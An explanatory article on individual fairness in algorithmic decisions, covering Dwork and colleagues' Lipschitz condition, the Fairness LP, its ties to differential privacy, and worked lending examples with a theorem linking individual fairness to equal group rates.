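# Individual Fairness: The Lipschitz Condition, the Choice of Similarity Metric, and Uses from Lending to Pricing

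## Why equal group rates and ignoring group membership were judged insufficient

Individual fairness requires that two people who are similar for the purpose of a decision face similar chances of each outcome. Computer scientists study it mainly for decisions that software makes or helps to make, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which advertisement a website shows, or whether a university admits an applicant. The idea resembles the old maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, and philosophers dispute whether that maxim is enough for fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) expressed individual fairness as a mathematical condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*.

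Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent discrimination against protected groups, such as racial minorities, while leaving the decision-maker as much freedom as possible. A lender has good reason to care who will repay, and an advertiser has good reason to care who will buy. But the researchers did not assume that the lender or advertiser could be trusted, so they imagined a separate, trusted party that holds the personal data and classifies people. The lender or advertiser only states which outcomes it prefers for which people.

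### The credit card offers

The motivating case came from online advertising. In August 2010, Emily Steel and Julia Angwin reported in The Wall Street Journal's *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* that the US bank Capital One was using a tracking company called [x+1] to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. Without knowing a visitor's name, [x+1] read the data passing between the visitor's computer and the site, looked up the computer's ZIP code, and used the market research firm Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups.

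The reporters asked eight people to try the site. Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, fell into a group that Nielsen calls "White Picket Fences", which has a median household income of $53,901. Capital One showed her some of its least generous cards, labeled "average credit", and she agreed that the label fitted her. Thomas Burney, a building contractor elsewhere in Colorado, saw only one card, a premium card with no annual fee and an initial interest rate of zero.

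Dwork and colleagues saw a risk of steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit. Eight visits could not show whether that was happening. The companies' defence rested partly on the absence of data about group membership, since [x+1] told The Wall Street Journal that its credit card services used no data on gender, ethnicity or age. Capital One said that visitors could still apply for any card and that it did not use [x+1] in lending decisions. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which monitored fair lending, said that steering could break the law "depending on how they do it".

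### Removing the protected attribute

The simplest safeguard against discrimination is to delete race, sex or another protected attribute from the data, which researchers call fairness through blindness or fairness through unawareness. It fails when other data carry the same information, a problem known as redundant encoding. For example, a white woman in North Carolina with a Black husband tested a system that placed her in a Nielsen group whose members supposedly bought rap music and read a hip-hop magazine, although nobody had entered anyone's race. She wondered whether the system had mixed her up with her husband.

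Dwork and colleagues expected the problem to grow as companies based decisions on months or years of online activity. They argued that erasing the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, and pointed to an informal study, nicknamed "Gaydar", that predicted men's sexual orientation from the stated preferences of their male friends. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody intends or notices it. A single item, such as a first name on a résumé, can be enough to reveal gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also gives the example of a browsing history, which reveals gender only when its entries are combined.

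Language models now make such inferences easily. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. The 18 models they tested had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.925 to 0.997 for identifying the candidate's ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Removing the languages cut Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130. The models also tended to favour variants with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, even though the qualifications were identical. Tan and colleagues chose the markers from common stereotypes, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

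A stricter kind of blindness would remove the proxies too, but they are hard to find. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by someone who works at the lender Upstart, explains why. A yes/no field that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few of its members may correlate only weakly with the group overall, yet every "yes" identifies a member. A fixed cut-off also misses more proxies for small groups. Suppose a lender flags a value only when at least 95% of the people who have it belong to the group. If the group is half the population, the value must be at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside it to be flagged. If the group is 3% of the population, the value must be about 614 times as common, so most proxies for that group will not be flagged.

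Removing a proxy can also discard information relevant to the decision. Length of credit history, one of Sharma's examples, can help a lender predict repayment but can also reveal an applicant's age. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who observed that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are justifiably used in the decision.

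Ignoring group membership can distort a model's estimates for the groups this is supposed to protect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform funded in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. So women were paying too much for their level of risk, and Black borrowers too little. The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a race- and gender-blind model from the same variables. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers.

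Adding statistically inferred race and gender corrected the estimates for every group, although the model's overall ability to rank borrowers by risk barely changed. US fair lending law forbids this correction, which would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised the rate for women by one and a half. Using group membership can make treatment match risk more closely, but it does not guarantee that a disadvantaged group benefits.

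### Equalising the rates

A regulator who cannot control the inputs might look at the results instead. Statistical parity requires outcomes to be distributed identically across groups, so if 30% of one group sees the premium card, 30% of the other must see it too. In practice, people often relax this requirement. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a common version in which one group's acceptance rate must be at least four-fifths of the other's, in line with a rule of thumb in US discrimination law.

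The equal-rates rule helps against redundant encoding. When both groups see the premium card at the same rate, an observer can't infer anything about a person's group from the fact that they saw it, however much the underlying data revealed. A familiar objection, which Coots and colleagues repeat for lending, is that unequal approval rates may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. Dwork and colleagues instead gave three examples in which the rates are equal but the treatment of individuals is still plainly unfair.

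**Reduced utility.** Suppose that the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the pattern is reversed. An employer who knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among finance students. The invented figures below show the effect in a population of 1,000.

| Students | Number | Invite all finance students | Invite finance students from the majority, engineers from the minority |
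|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, finance, talented | 450 | yes | yes |
| Majority, engineering, less talented | 450 | no | no |
| Minority, engineering, talented | 50 | no | yes |
| Minority, finance, less talented | 50 | yes | no |

Inviting all finance students reaches 450 of the 900 majority students and 50 of the 100 minority students. That is 50% of each group, so statistical parity holds exactly. The employer is right about 900 of the 1,000 students and may be quite satisfied, but all 100 mistakes fall on the minority, whose talented members are all turned away. The rule in the last column makes no mistakes and also invites 50% of each group, so a parity check cannot distinguish the two rules. A blindness check would pass the finance rule and fail the accurate one, because only the accurate one uses group membership.

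**Self-fulfilling prophecy.** A hostile decision-maker can meet a quota by deliberately choosing weak candidates from the protected group, then cite their poor record as a reason to stop selecting from that group. Carelessness has a similar effect. If half the applicants in each group would repay a loan, a lender could approve the best half of one group and a random half of the other. Approval rates would match, but about half of the second group's borrowers would default. Dwork and colleagues had heard of something similar in hiring, where auditors checked that certain firms interviewed enough minority candidates but were less careful to check whether the firms invited the strongest ones.

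**Subset targeting.** Equal rates between groups do not imply equal treatment of the people within them. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one in ten HIV-positive people has AIDS. An advertiser could refuse to deal with everyone who has AIDS and with a random tenth of the people without HIV. The refusal rate is then 10% both for HIV-positive people and for everyone else, so parity holds, but the advertiser has shut out everyone with AIDS and lost little other business. An advertiser can also show an advertisement equally often to a protected group and to outsiders, but pick the members who are likely to want the product and the outsiders who are not. A click is then strong evidence of membership in the protected group.

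### The catalogue of discriminatory practices

Dwork and colleagues collected the abuses they wanted to rule out in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils". It has six entries:

- Blatant explicit discrimination: the decision-maker checks for membership of the protected group and gives members a worse outcome.
- Discrimination through redundant encoding: the decision-maker replaces that check with another that has practically the same effect.
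- Redlining: a firm denies or limits financial services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour.
- Cutting off a segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented, even if its members are a minority there.
- Self-fulfilling prophecy, as described above.
- Reverse tokenism: a bank accused of bias points to an obviously better-qualified applicant from outside the protected group whom it also rejected. It has sacrificed one good customer to have an answer to every complaint.

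They address the last two by forbidding arbitrary distinctions between similar people. A bank could not reject its token reject while accepting applicants just like that person, or reject a strong minority applicant while accepting equally strong applicants from the majority. How well the rule protects against redundant encoding and redlining depends on which people it counts as similar.

Requiring similar people to be treated alike leaves gaps in protection, and Dwork and colleagues described one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a protected group. Ninety of the 100 have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900, and the rule treats people with low and high scores as very different. A bank that dislikes the protected group can replace its modest offer to low scorers with a message designed to drive them away. The bank follows the rule because it treats all low scorers alike, but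 it loses 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else.

### What "awareness" means

Dwork and colleagues proposed starting instead from a similarity metric, which assigns a distance to every pair of people for a given task. If the distance is near zero, the two should be treated almost identically, and if it is near one, the decision-maker is free to treat them very differently. The "awareness" in the title comes from the metric, which may take protected attributes into account. In the student example, it would place a minority engineer close to a majority finance student, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork called this "cross-cultural awareness". She had conceded in an earlier interview, excerpted in The Living Library's *Algorithms and Bias*, that using sensitive information to be fair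 may seem counterintuitive, since the instinct is to hide it.

The decision is partly a lottery, because a fixed cut-off would give opposite answers to two nearly identical applicants on either side of it. If the procedure instead assigns each person a probability, the probabilities can change gradually. For example, if eleven loan applicants are in a row, each at a distance of 0.1 from the next, the chance of the better offer may rise by at most ten percentage points at each step, from zero for the first applicant to certainty for the last. A function is Lipschitz when its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the input is the person, the output is the set of chances, and the metric limits how much the chances can differ between two people.

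This leaves the decision-maker considerable discretion. Using the same metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another people with poor credit. But the metric has to change with the task. Dwork gave the example that treating people differently makes perfect sense in advertisements for hair products but is illegal in advertisements for financial products.

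Whether a decision counts as fair then depends on who defines how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Five years later Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she did not think people could agree on who should be treated similarly to whom, but she still wanted the metric published so that they could argue about it.

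## The Lipschitz condition and the linear program that applies it

If a regulator publishes a similarity metric for a task, whether based on human judgement or data, anyone who knows a decision-maker's procedure can check by arithmetic whether that procedure is individually fair. The decision-maker can also calculate which passing procedure best serves its own interests.

### The definition

Let V be the set of people and A the set of possible outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse". A decision procedure M takes a person x and produces M(x), a list of probabilities with one entry for each outcome. The similarity metric d assigns a number d(x, y) to every pair of people, and an outcome distance D assigns a number to every pair of probability lists. The procedure satisfies the Lipschitz condition when

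D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y in V.

The condition applies to each pair of people separately, so a procedure fails if it treats the two people in even one pair too differently. Because the condition limits only differences in treatment, a lender that refuses everyone satisfies it, as does one that gives everyone the same 30% chance of a loan. At least one procedure therefore always satisfies the condition.

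*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still calls this the canonical formulation. Many later authors add a constant K and write D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ K × d(x, y). *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) counts a model as individually fair when the constant is at most one. Multiplying every d(x, y) by K gives the same rule, so the constant only changes the units. If the outcome distance has an upper limit and the dataset is finite, with no two people at distance zero, every procedure satisfies the condition for some K. Calling a model "Lipschitz" then means little without the constant and the scale of d.

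Dwork and colleagues' definition works with any distance d that is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero from a person to themselves. Mathematicians also require a metric to obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from x to z may not exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The definition does not need this condition, but some of their theorems do, including the main results on when individual fairness produces equal rates across groups.

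A regulator who ignores the triangle inequality may get a stricter rule than intended. Suppose the regulator sets d(A, B) to 0.1, d(B, C) to 0.3 and d(A, C) to 0.9, meaning to let the lender treat A and C very differently. The treatment of A and B can differ by at most 0.1, and that of B and C by at most 0.3, so the treatment of A and C can differ by at most 0.4.

### Two ways to measure a difference in treatment

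Dwork and colleagues considered two choices for D. The total variation distance between probability lists P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences:

Dtv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all outcomes a.

For example, one visitor to a bank's website has a 50% chance of seeing a premium card, a 30% chance of seeing a standard card and a 20% chance of seeing no card. Another visitor's chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the total variation distance is half their sum, or 0.1. For a yes/no decision, the distance is the difference between the two people's chances of getting a yes.

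Total variation distance never exceeds one, so the regulator has to scale d to match. Similar people should be at a distance close to zero and very dissimilar people close to one. A distance of one or more imposes no limit at all. Dwork and colleagues considered this need for scaling a weakness and suggested that the relative distance might be a better choice:

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value of |ln(P(a) / Q(a))| over all outcomes a.

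The relative distance compares probabilities by their ratio. If d(x, y) is 0.1, each outcome's probability may differ between x and y by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A distance of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and a distance of 5 allows a factor of 148. The distance between similar people should therefore be far below 1, and the distance between dissimilar people far above 1, with no upper limit.

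The two measures can disagree sharply about the same gap, as these yes/no decisions show.

| Chance of yes for two people | Total variation distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 54% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.04 | 1.61 |
| 0% and 4% | 0.04 | infinite |

Relative distance is better at detecting unequal access to something scarce, such as a scholarship, where one person may have five times another's chance even though both chances are small. But if an outcome is impossible for one person and possible for another, the relative distance between them is infinite, so no finite d permits the difference.

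Total variation distance is never larger than relative distance (D∞), so a procedure that satisfies the condition under relative distance also satisfies it under total variation distance with the same d. The reverse is not necessarily true. A regulator should not expect the same values of d to suit both. A distance of 0.9 barely constrains a decision-maker under total variation distance, but under relative distance it keeps two people's probabilities of any given outcome within a factor of about 2.5.

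### The Fairness LP

Many procedures satisfy the condition for any given metric. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues used a loss function, L(x, a), which gives the decision-maker's loss when person x receives outcome a. A profit counts as a negative loss. They looked for the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

Write p(x, a) for the probability that person x receives outcome a. These probabilities are the unknowns. The Fairness LP is:

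- Minimise the average, over all people x, of Σ p(x, a) × L(x, a), summed over the outcomes.
- Each p(x, a) is at least zero, and each person's probabilities add up to one.
- D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people.

The "LP" stands for linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can solve such problems exactly. The first two lines are plainly linear, and the third becomes linear after some rewriting. Under relative distance, it turns into the inequality

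p(x, a) ≤ e^d(x, y) × p(y, a)

for every outcome and for each pair in both orders. The metric is known in advance, so e^d(x, y) is just a number. Under total variation distance with a yes/no decision, the chance of yes for x minus the chance for y may not exceed d(x, y), and the same holds with x and y swapped. With more outcomes, the program needs an extra unknown for each absolute difference.

The program's size is polynomial in the number of people and outcomes, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Under relative distance, it has one unknown for each combination of person and outcome, and the number of inequalities grows with the square of the number of people. The program covers only the people in V, and extending the solution to new applicants is a separate problem.

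The lender can choose any loss function, whether it reflects an honest forecast of repayments or prejudice against some applicants. However large a loss the lender claims, the program keeps the difference between any two applicants' chances of a loan within the limit set by the metric.

### Three loan applicants

Suppose a lender has three applicants, A, B and C, where d(A, B) is 0.1, d(B, C) is 0.3 and d(A, C) is 0.4. Approving A earns the lender 3, approving either B or C loses it 1, and refusing an applicant earns nothing. The table shows the approval probabilities that earn the lender the most under each rule.

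| Rule | A | B | C | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Relative distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves only A. Under total variation distance, B's chance can be at most 0.1 below A's, and C's at most 0.4 below A's. Write a for A's chance. When a is at least 0.4, the lender can earn no more than

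3a − (a − 0.1) − (a − 0.4) = a + 0.5.

This is largest when A is certain of approval, which leaves B with a chance of 0.9 and C with 0.6. (If a is below 0.4, the lender earns less than 1.) The constraint between A and C has no additional effect, because the other two constraints already keep their chances within 0.4 of each other.

Under relative distance, if A is certain to be approved, B and C must be too. B's chance of refusal may be at most e^0.1 times A's, which is zero, and a similar limit applies to C. The lender then approves all three and earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Giving A some chance of refusal would let the lender sometimes refuse B and C, but it would lose more on A than it saved on them. For example, approval chances of about 0.61, 0.57 and 0.43 for A, B and C satisfy the condition but earn only 0.84.

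This result depends on how valuable A is. If approving A earned 2.5 instead of 3, approving everyone would earn 0.5, while the best available chances would be 0.61, 0.57 and 0.43, which would earn 0.54. Under total variation distance, the best chances would still be 1, 0.9 and 0.6. Changing the outcome distance can therefore turn a guaranteed approval into a lottery even though the metric stays the same.

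### Why the procedure uses chance

If the lender had to give each applicant a definite yes or no, it could not use the second row of the table. The total variation distance between two definite decisions is zero if they agree and one if they differ, so any two people less than one apart must receive the same decision. The lender would have to approve all three applicants or none, and could earn at most 1. In a large population, a chain of small distances would usually connect everyone, so they would all have to receive the same decision. Under relative distance, different definite decisions are infinitely far apart, so any finite metric requires the same decision for everyone.

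Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved a related result for people who can spend resources to raise their scores, such as students who take up activities to impress a university. They measured how similar applicants are by the ordinary distance between their features, and let decisions differ by up to a constant K times that distance. Under fairly mild assumptions, a fixed cut-off breaks this condition however large K is, because some people who are almost identical receive opposite decisions.

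The applicants' costs jump as well. A person who can barely afford to reach the cut-off pays to do so, while someone slightly further away pays nothing. Zuo and Khalili showed that drawing the cut-off at random removes both jumps, provided that the draw does not concentrate too much probability in any narrow range. They divided the possible cut-offs into bins and used a linear program to find the most accurate acceptable distribution. The program has one unknown per bin, so its size does not grow with the number of people.

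Randomised decisions let people try again until they get the answer they want. They can also give the same person different decisions on different occasions, which seems unfair in itself. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) noted both problems in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* and studied how to replace randomised decisions with a deterministic rule while preserving individual fairness.

One simple method is to draw a single number between zero and one and approve everyone whose chance of approval is at least that high. In the example, the lender approves all three applicants if the number is at most 0.6, A and B if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and only A if it is higher. The expected earnings are still 1.5. B and C receive different decisions 30% of the time, which equals the gap between their chances of approval. If the lender drew a separate number for each applicant, B and C would receive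 different decisions 42% of the time.

Wu and colleagues proved that no other method preserves fairness better than a shared draw. However, a shared draw makes the total number of approvals less predictable, because every decision depends on the same random number. They also found that an earlier method, which in effect gives different people unrelated thresholds, can treat similar people almost as differently as a coin toss would.

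Once the lender has drawn the shared number, it applies a fixed cut-off, and two nearly identical applicants may fall on opposite sides of it. Their chances were similar only before the draw. Wu and colleagues also showed that if people's characteristics vary continuously, a random choice from a finite list of definite rules cannot satisfy the condition exactly, unless every rule on the list treats everyone alike. But the shortfall can be small. For example, rounding the drawn number to three decimal places lets the difference between two applicants' chances exceed the permitted amount by no more than about 0.001.

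### The data owner and the vendor

Dwork and colleagues called the trusted party the data owner and the lender or advertiser the vendor. In their version of the credit card case, the tracking company [x+1] is the data owner and Capital One is the vendor.

The vendor can express its preferences through the loss function, which the vendor, the data owner or both together may define. The data owner solves the Fairness LP, draws an outcome for each person and passes it to the vendor. In the credit card case, the outcome is a market category, and the bank decides which cards to show people in that category.

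Dwork and colleagues showed that the bank cannot break the Lipschitz condition if it uses only the category to make its decision. This matters because the bank decides after the fair procedure has finished, and a regulator might worry that it could bring back discrimination at that point. Further processing of the outcome, random or not, cannot increase the distance between two people's chances under either outcome distance.

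For example, suppose one visitor has a 90% chance of being in the first of two categories and another has a 60% chance. The bank shows its premium card to 80% of people in the first category and 10% of people in the second. The first visitor's chance of seeing the card is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the second's is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.21. The bank could keep the gap at 0.30 by always showing the card to one category and never to the other, but it could not widen the gap.

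The guarantee holds only if the vendor knows nothing else about the person. If the bank also sees a visitor's ZIP code and uses it to choose the card, two visitors in the same category may have very different chances of getting a given card. Even a bank that sees only the category can make an outcome worse for everyone who receives it without breaking the condition. It can replace a modest offer with a hostile message, as in the earlier example of the bank that drove away all its low scorers.

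### Differential privacy as a special case

Dwork had earlier helped develop differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A differentially private system randomizes its answers so that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues showed that this requirement is the Lipschitz condition applied to databases instead of people.

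To see this, let x and y be two databases and set

d(x, y) = ε × the number of records that are in one database but not the other,

where ε is a small positive number chosen by the designer. Under relative distance, the Lipschitz condition then allows the probability of any answer to change by a factor of at most e^ε for each record added or removed, which is the definition of ε-differential privacy. If ε is 0.1, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.105, and ten records by a factor of at most 2.7. The usual definition mentions only databases that differ by one record, but the two versions are equivalent because the factors multiply as records are added or removed one at a time.

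| | Individual fairness | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs compared | People | Databases |
| Distance between inputs | Dissimilarity for the task | ε times the number of differing records |
| Result of the procedure | A decision about a person | An answer to a question |
| Loss to minimise | The vendor's loss | The error in the answer |

Under relative distance, fairness also provides some privacy. A vendor that sees only the outcome learns little about which of two similar people received it, because the outcome was almost equally likely for both.

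Privacy researchers have also used ordinary distance on a map instead of counting records. In *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014) considered a phone that reports a randomly altered location, and required nearby places to have similar chances of producing any given report. In an experiment with data from Beijing, they chose ε so that the chances for neighbouring squares, about 0.7 kilometres apart, differed by a factor of at most about two. They found the most accurate reports that met this requirement by solving a linear program with the same form as the Fairness LP under relative distance.

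### How large a problem computers can solve

The two programs have the same form, so experience with location privacy gives some idea of how hard the Fairness LP would be to solve in practice. A polynomial-size program can still be very large. With 1,000 people and a yes/no decision, the Fairness LP under relative distance has 2,000 unknowns and about two million inequalities comparing pairs of people. A bank with a million customers would have to compare about 500 billion pairs.

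Location programs grow even faster, because every place on the map is also a possible report. With 1,000 places, there are about a billion inequalities. *PAnDA* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) reports that most earlier methods based on linear programs handled no more than 100 places, and the best reached about 1,000. It handled 5,000 by solving the program only for a sample of representative places and accepting a small probability that the privacy condition would fail. *DISTA-LP* (Oluwole, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of about 500 places in its setting for methods that solve the whole program on one machine. A lending program with only two outcomes would be much smaller for the same number of inputs, but these figures suggest that a lender could not simply enter its entire customer list.

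Bordenabe and colleagues removed most of the inequalities without weakening the guarantee. They connected the places in a sparse network and imposed the condition only on directly connected pairs. The triangle inequality then limits the difference between all other pairs, just as the limits for A and B and for B and C made the limit for A and C unnecessary. A route through the network may be longer than the direct distance, so they tightened the remaining limits to compensate. On a map of Paris divided into 35 squares, for example, one network lengthened distances by at most 8%. For places on a map, the number of inequalities then grows with the square of the number of places instead of the cube. The solution is slightly less accurate than the optimum.

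### The exponential mechanism

Dwork and colleagues also gave a faster method that needs no linear program. It adapts the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced for differential privacy in 2007. In its simplest form, the method randomly assigns each person x to some person y in the population, possibly x. In effect, x then receives whatever treatment suits y. The loss is the distance d(x, y). Assigning everyone to themselves would make the loss zero but would treat even the most similar people completely differently.

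The mechanism instead makes nearby people the most likely choices:

probability that x is assigned to y = e^(−d(x, y)/2) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of e^(−d(x, y)/2) over all y, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this satisfies the Lipschitz condition under relative distance, replace x with another person x′. By the triangle inequality, the top of the fraction changes by a factor of at most e^(d(x, x′)/2). The sum at the bottom changes by at most the same factor, so the whole fraction changes by at most e^d(x, x′), which is the permitted amount.

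Dwork and colleagues wrote the formula without dividing the distance by two. A theorem in *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics* (2010) indicates that, in general, this version guarantees only that the difference stays within twice the permitted amount. The error appears in the example of the three loan applicants. Without the halving, C is assigned to herself with probability 0.415 and A is assigned to C with probability 0.260, a ratio of 1.59, but a distance of 0.4 permits only 1.49. With the halving, the ratio falls to 1.26. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) uses the halved version. The correction changes only the constants in the results that follow.

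#### When the loss stays small

The mechanism works well if no one has too many others at moderate distances. It is unlikely to choose any particular distant person, but a large enough crowd of them could still receive most of the probability. Dwork and colleagues measured this crowding with the doubling dimension, the smallest number k such that, for any person and any radius R, 2^k balls of radius R/2 can cover everyone within distance R of that person. On a line, two intervals of half the length cover any interval, so the doubling dimension is 1. In a plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, so the dimension is about 2.8. A metric based on a single credit score resembles the line, while one that combines many unrelated characteristics has a higher dimension.

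They proved that if the doubling dimension is bounded and no two people are closer than some fixed minimum distance, the average loss stays below a constant, however many people there are. The number of people within distance r grows no faster than a power of r, while the chance of choosing someone at distance r shrinks exponentially, so distant people contribute little to the average. If some people are closer together than the minimum, the data owner can apply the mechanism to well-spaced representatives and treat everyone else like their nearest representative. This slightly increases the loss and slightly weakens the fairness guarantee.

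This theorem is useful only when the population is spread over distances much larger than the constant. If no two people are more than a distance of 1 apart, even a completely random assignment has an average loss of at most 1. The theorem is also of little use for ordinary differential privacy, because the space of possible databases has a large doubling dimension.

#### Why some loss is unavoidable

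Dwork and colleagues then showed that no procedure satisfying the condition can avoid a loss that grows with dimension on every population. For every k ≥ 2, there are populations with a doubling dimension of order k in which any procedure that satisfies the condition under relative distance has an average loss at least proportional to k.

Their proof places a large number of people on a high-dimensional sphere and assumes, for contradiction, that the average loss is below k/100. Take k = 10. Within distance 10 of a typical person x, there are then about 100,000 people who are well separated from one another and are each assigned to someone very close to themselves at least half the time. By the Lipschitz condition, x must be assigned to the neighbourhood of each of these people with probability at least e^(−10)/2, or about 0.00002. The neighbourhoods do not overlap, so these probabilities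 can add up to at most one, but they add up to more than two. The average loss therefore cannot be as low as assumed.

The lower bound grows in proportion to the dimension, but the upper bound for the exponential mechanism grows at least exponentially, and Dwork and colleagues asked whether anyone could improve the upper bound. Boedihardjo and colleagues, who were studying privacy, found that for a ball in Euclidean space or any other normed space, the best possible loss grows in proportion to the dimension until it reaches the order of the ball's radius. They measured the loss for the worst-placed input, which is a stricter test than the average.

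Their analysis also implies that, in any space of doubling dimension k, the loss grows in proportion to k if the exponential mechanism chooses only among well-spaced representatives. In such a space, a ball of radius r ≥ s/2 contains at most (4r/s)^k points that are more than s apart, and their bound on the loss depends only on such counts. So the exponential growth came from the original method and its proof, and fairness requires a loss that grows only in proportion to the dimension. A regulator who adds unrelated characteristics to a metric should still expect decisions to fit individuals less closely, unless the distances grow as well.

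## When similar treatment of individuals yields equal rates across groups

The Lipschitz condition compares individuals rather than groups, but a regulator who imposes it may still want to know how far apart two groups' approval rates could be. Dwork and colleagues proved that the similarity metric limits this gap, so the regulator can calculate the limit before seeing any lender's procedure.

### The earthmover theorem

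The limit is the earthmover distance between the groups, also called the Wasserstein distance. Imagine moving the members of group S to new positions until they are distributed exactly like group T. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance, under the similarity metric, that achieves this. The theorem has two parts, both for total variation distance:

- No procedure that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can produce a gap between the groups larger than the earthmover distance.
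- If no two people are more than 1 apart, some procedure that satisfies the condition produces a gap exactly that large.

Suppose applicants have scores of 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and the distance between two people is the difference between their scores.

| Score | Share of S | Share of T | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | none | 50% | 40% |

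Raising every score in S by 0.2 makes the groups identical. Raising only the lower half, by 0.4, does the same and also changes scores by 0.2 on average. No smaller average change is enough, because the average score has to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.2, and approval rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. In the last column, each person's chance of approval equals their score. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition and produces the largest possible gap, with the lender approving 10% of S and 30% of T.

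The theorem also covers decisions with more than two outcomes. Merging the outcomes that S receives more often than T into one class, and the rest into another, turns any such decision into a yes/no decision with the same gap between the groups. Merging cannot break the Lipschitz condition, so having more outcomes never allows a larger gap than the yes/no case does.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises the result by saying that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the earthmover distance between the groups is small. A small distance guarantees similar rates under every individually fair procedure, but a large distance only makes unequal rates possible. For example, a lender that approves everyone has equal approval rates however different the groups are.

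Equal average scores do not guarantee a small earthmover distance between groups. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, showed how a decision-maker can exploit this. Suppose everyone in one group has a 50% chance of approval, while half of the other group has a 30% chance and half has 70%. Both groups' approval rates are 50%. The decision-maker then lowers every chance between 40% and 50% to 40%, and every higher chance by ten points. No two people's chances end up further apart than before, so a procedure that was individually fair remains so. But the first group's approval rate falls to 40%, while the second's falls only to 45%. The earthmover distance between the groups' original chances is 0.2, which allows a gap of up to 20 points in their approval rates.

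### Why the limit holds

The first part of the theorem has a short proof. Any plan for moving S onto T pairs members of S with members of T. Within each pair, the two people's chances of approval differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the average distance moved. This holds for every plan, so the gap between the groups is at most the average distance under the plan that makes it smallest.

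To show that some procedure reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues wrote the search for the largest gap as a linear program. The unknowns are people's chances of approval, and each pair of people adds a constraint. Every linear program has a dual, a second program that finds the tightest bound obtainable by adding up multiples of the constraints. Here each multiple is the amount moved between one pair of people, and the bound is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the distance between the pair. The dual is therefore the earthmover problem, and because the two programs have the same optimal value, the largest gap equals the smallest such sum.

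This argument relies on the triangle inequality. The earlier metric that violated it set d(A, C) at 0.9, although the limits through B allowed a difference of only 0.4. If everyone in S is like A and everyone in T is like C, the earthmover distance is 0.9, but the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 40 percentage points. The second part of the theorem also requires distances of at most 1. If everyone in S is at a distance of 5 from everyone in T, the earthmover distance is 5, but approval rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points.

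Under relative distance, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap between groups, but the true maximum may be much lower. With the three scores above, the largest possible gap is about nine points, which the lender can reach with approval chances of about 41%, 50% and 59%. Dwork and colleagues left open whether an exact formula exists for this case.

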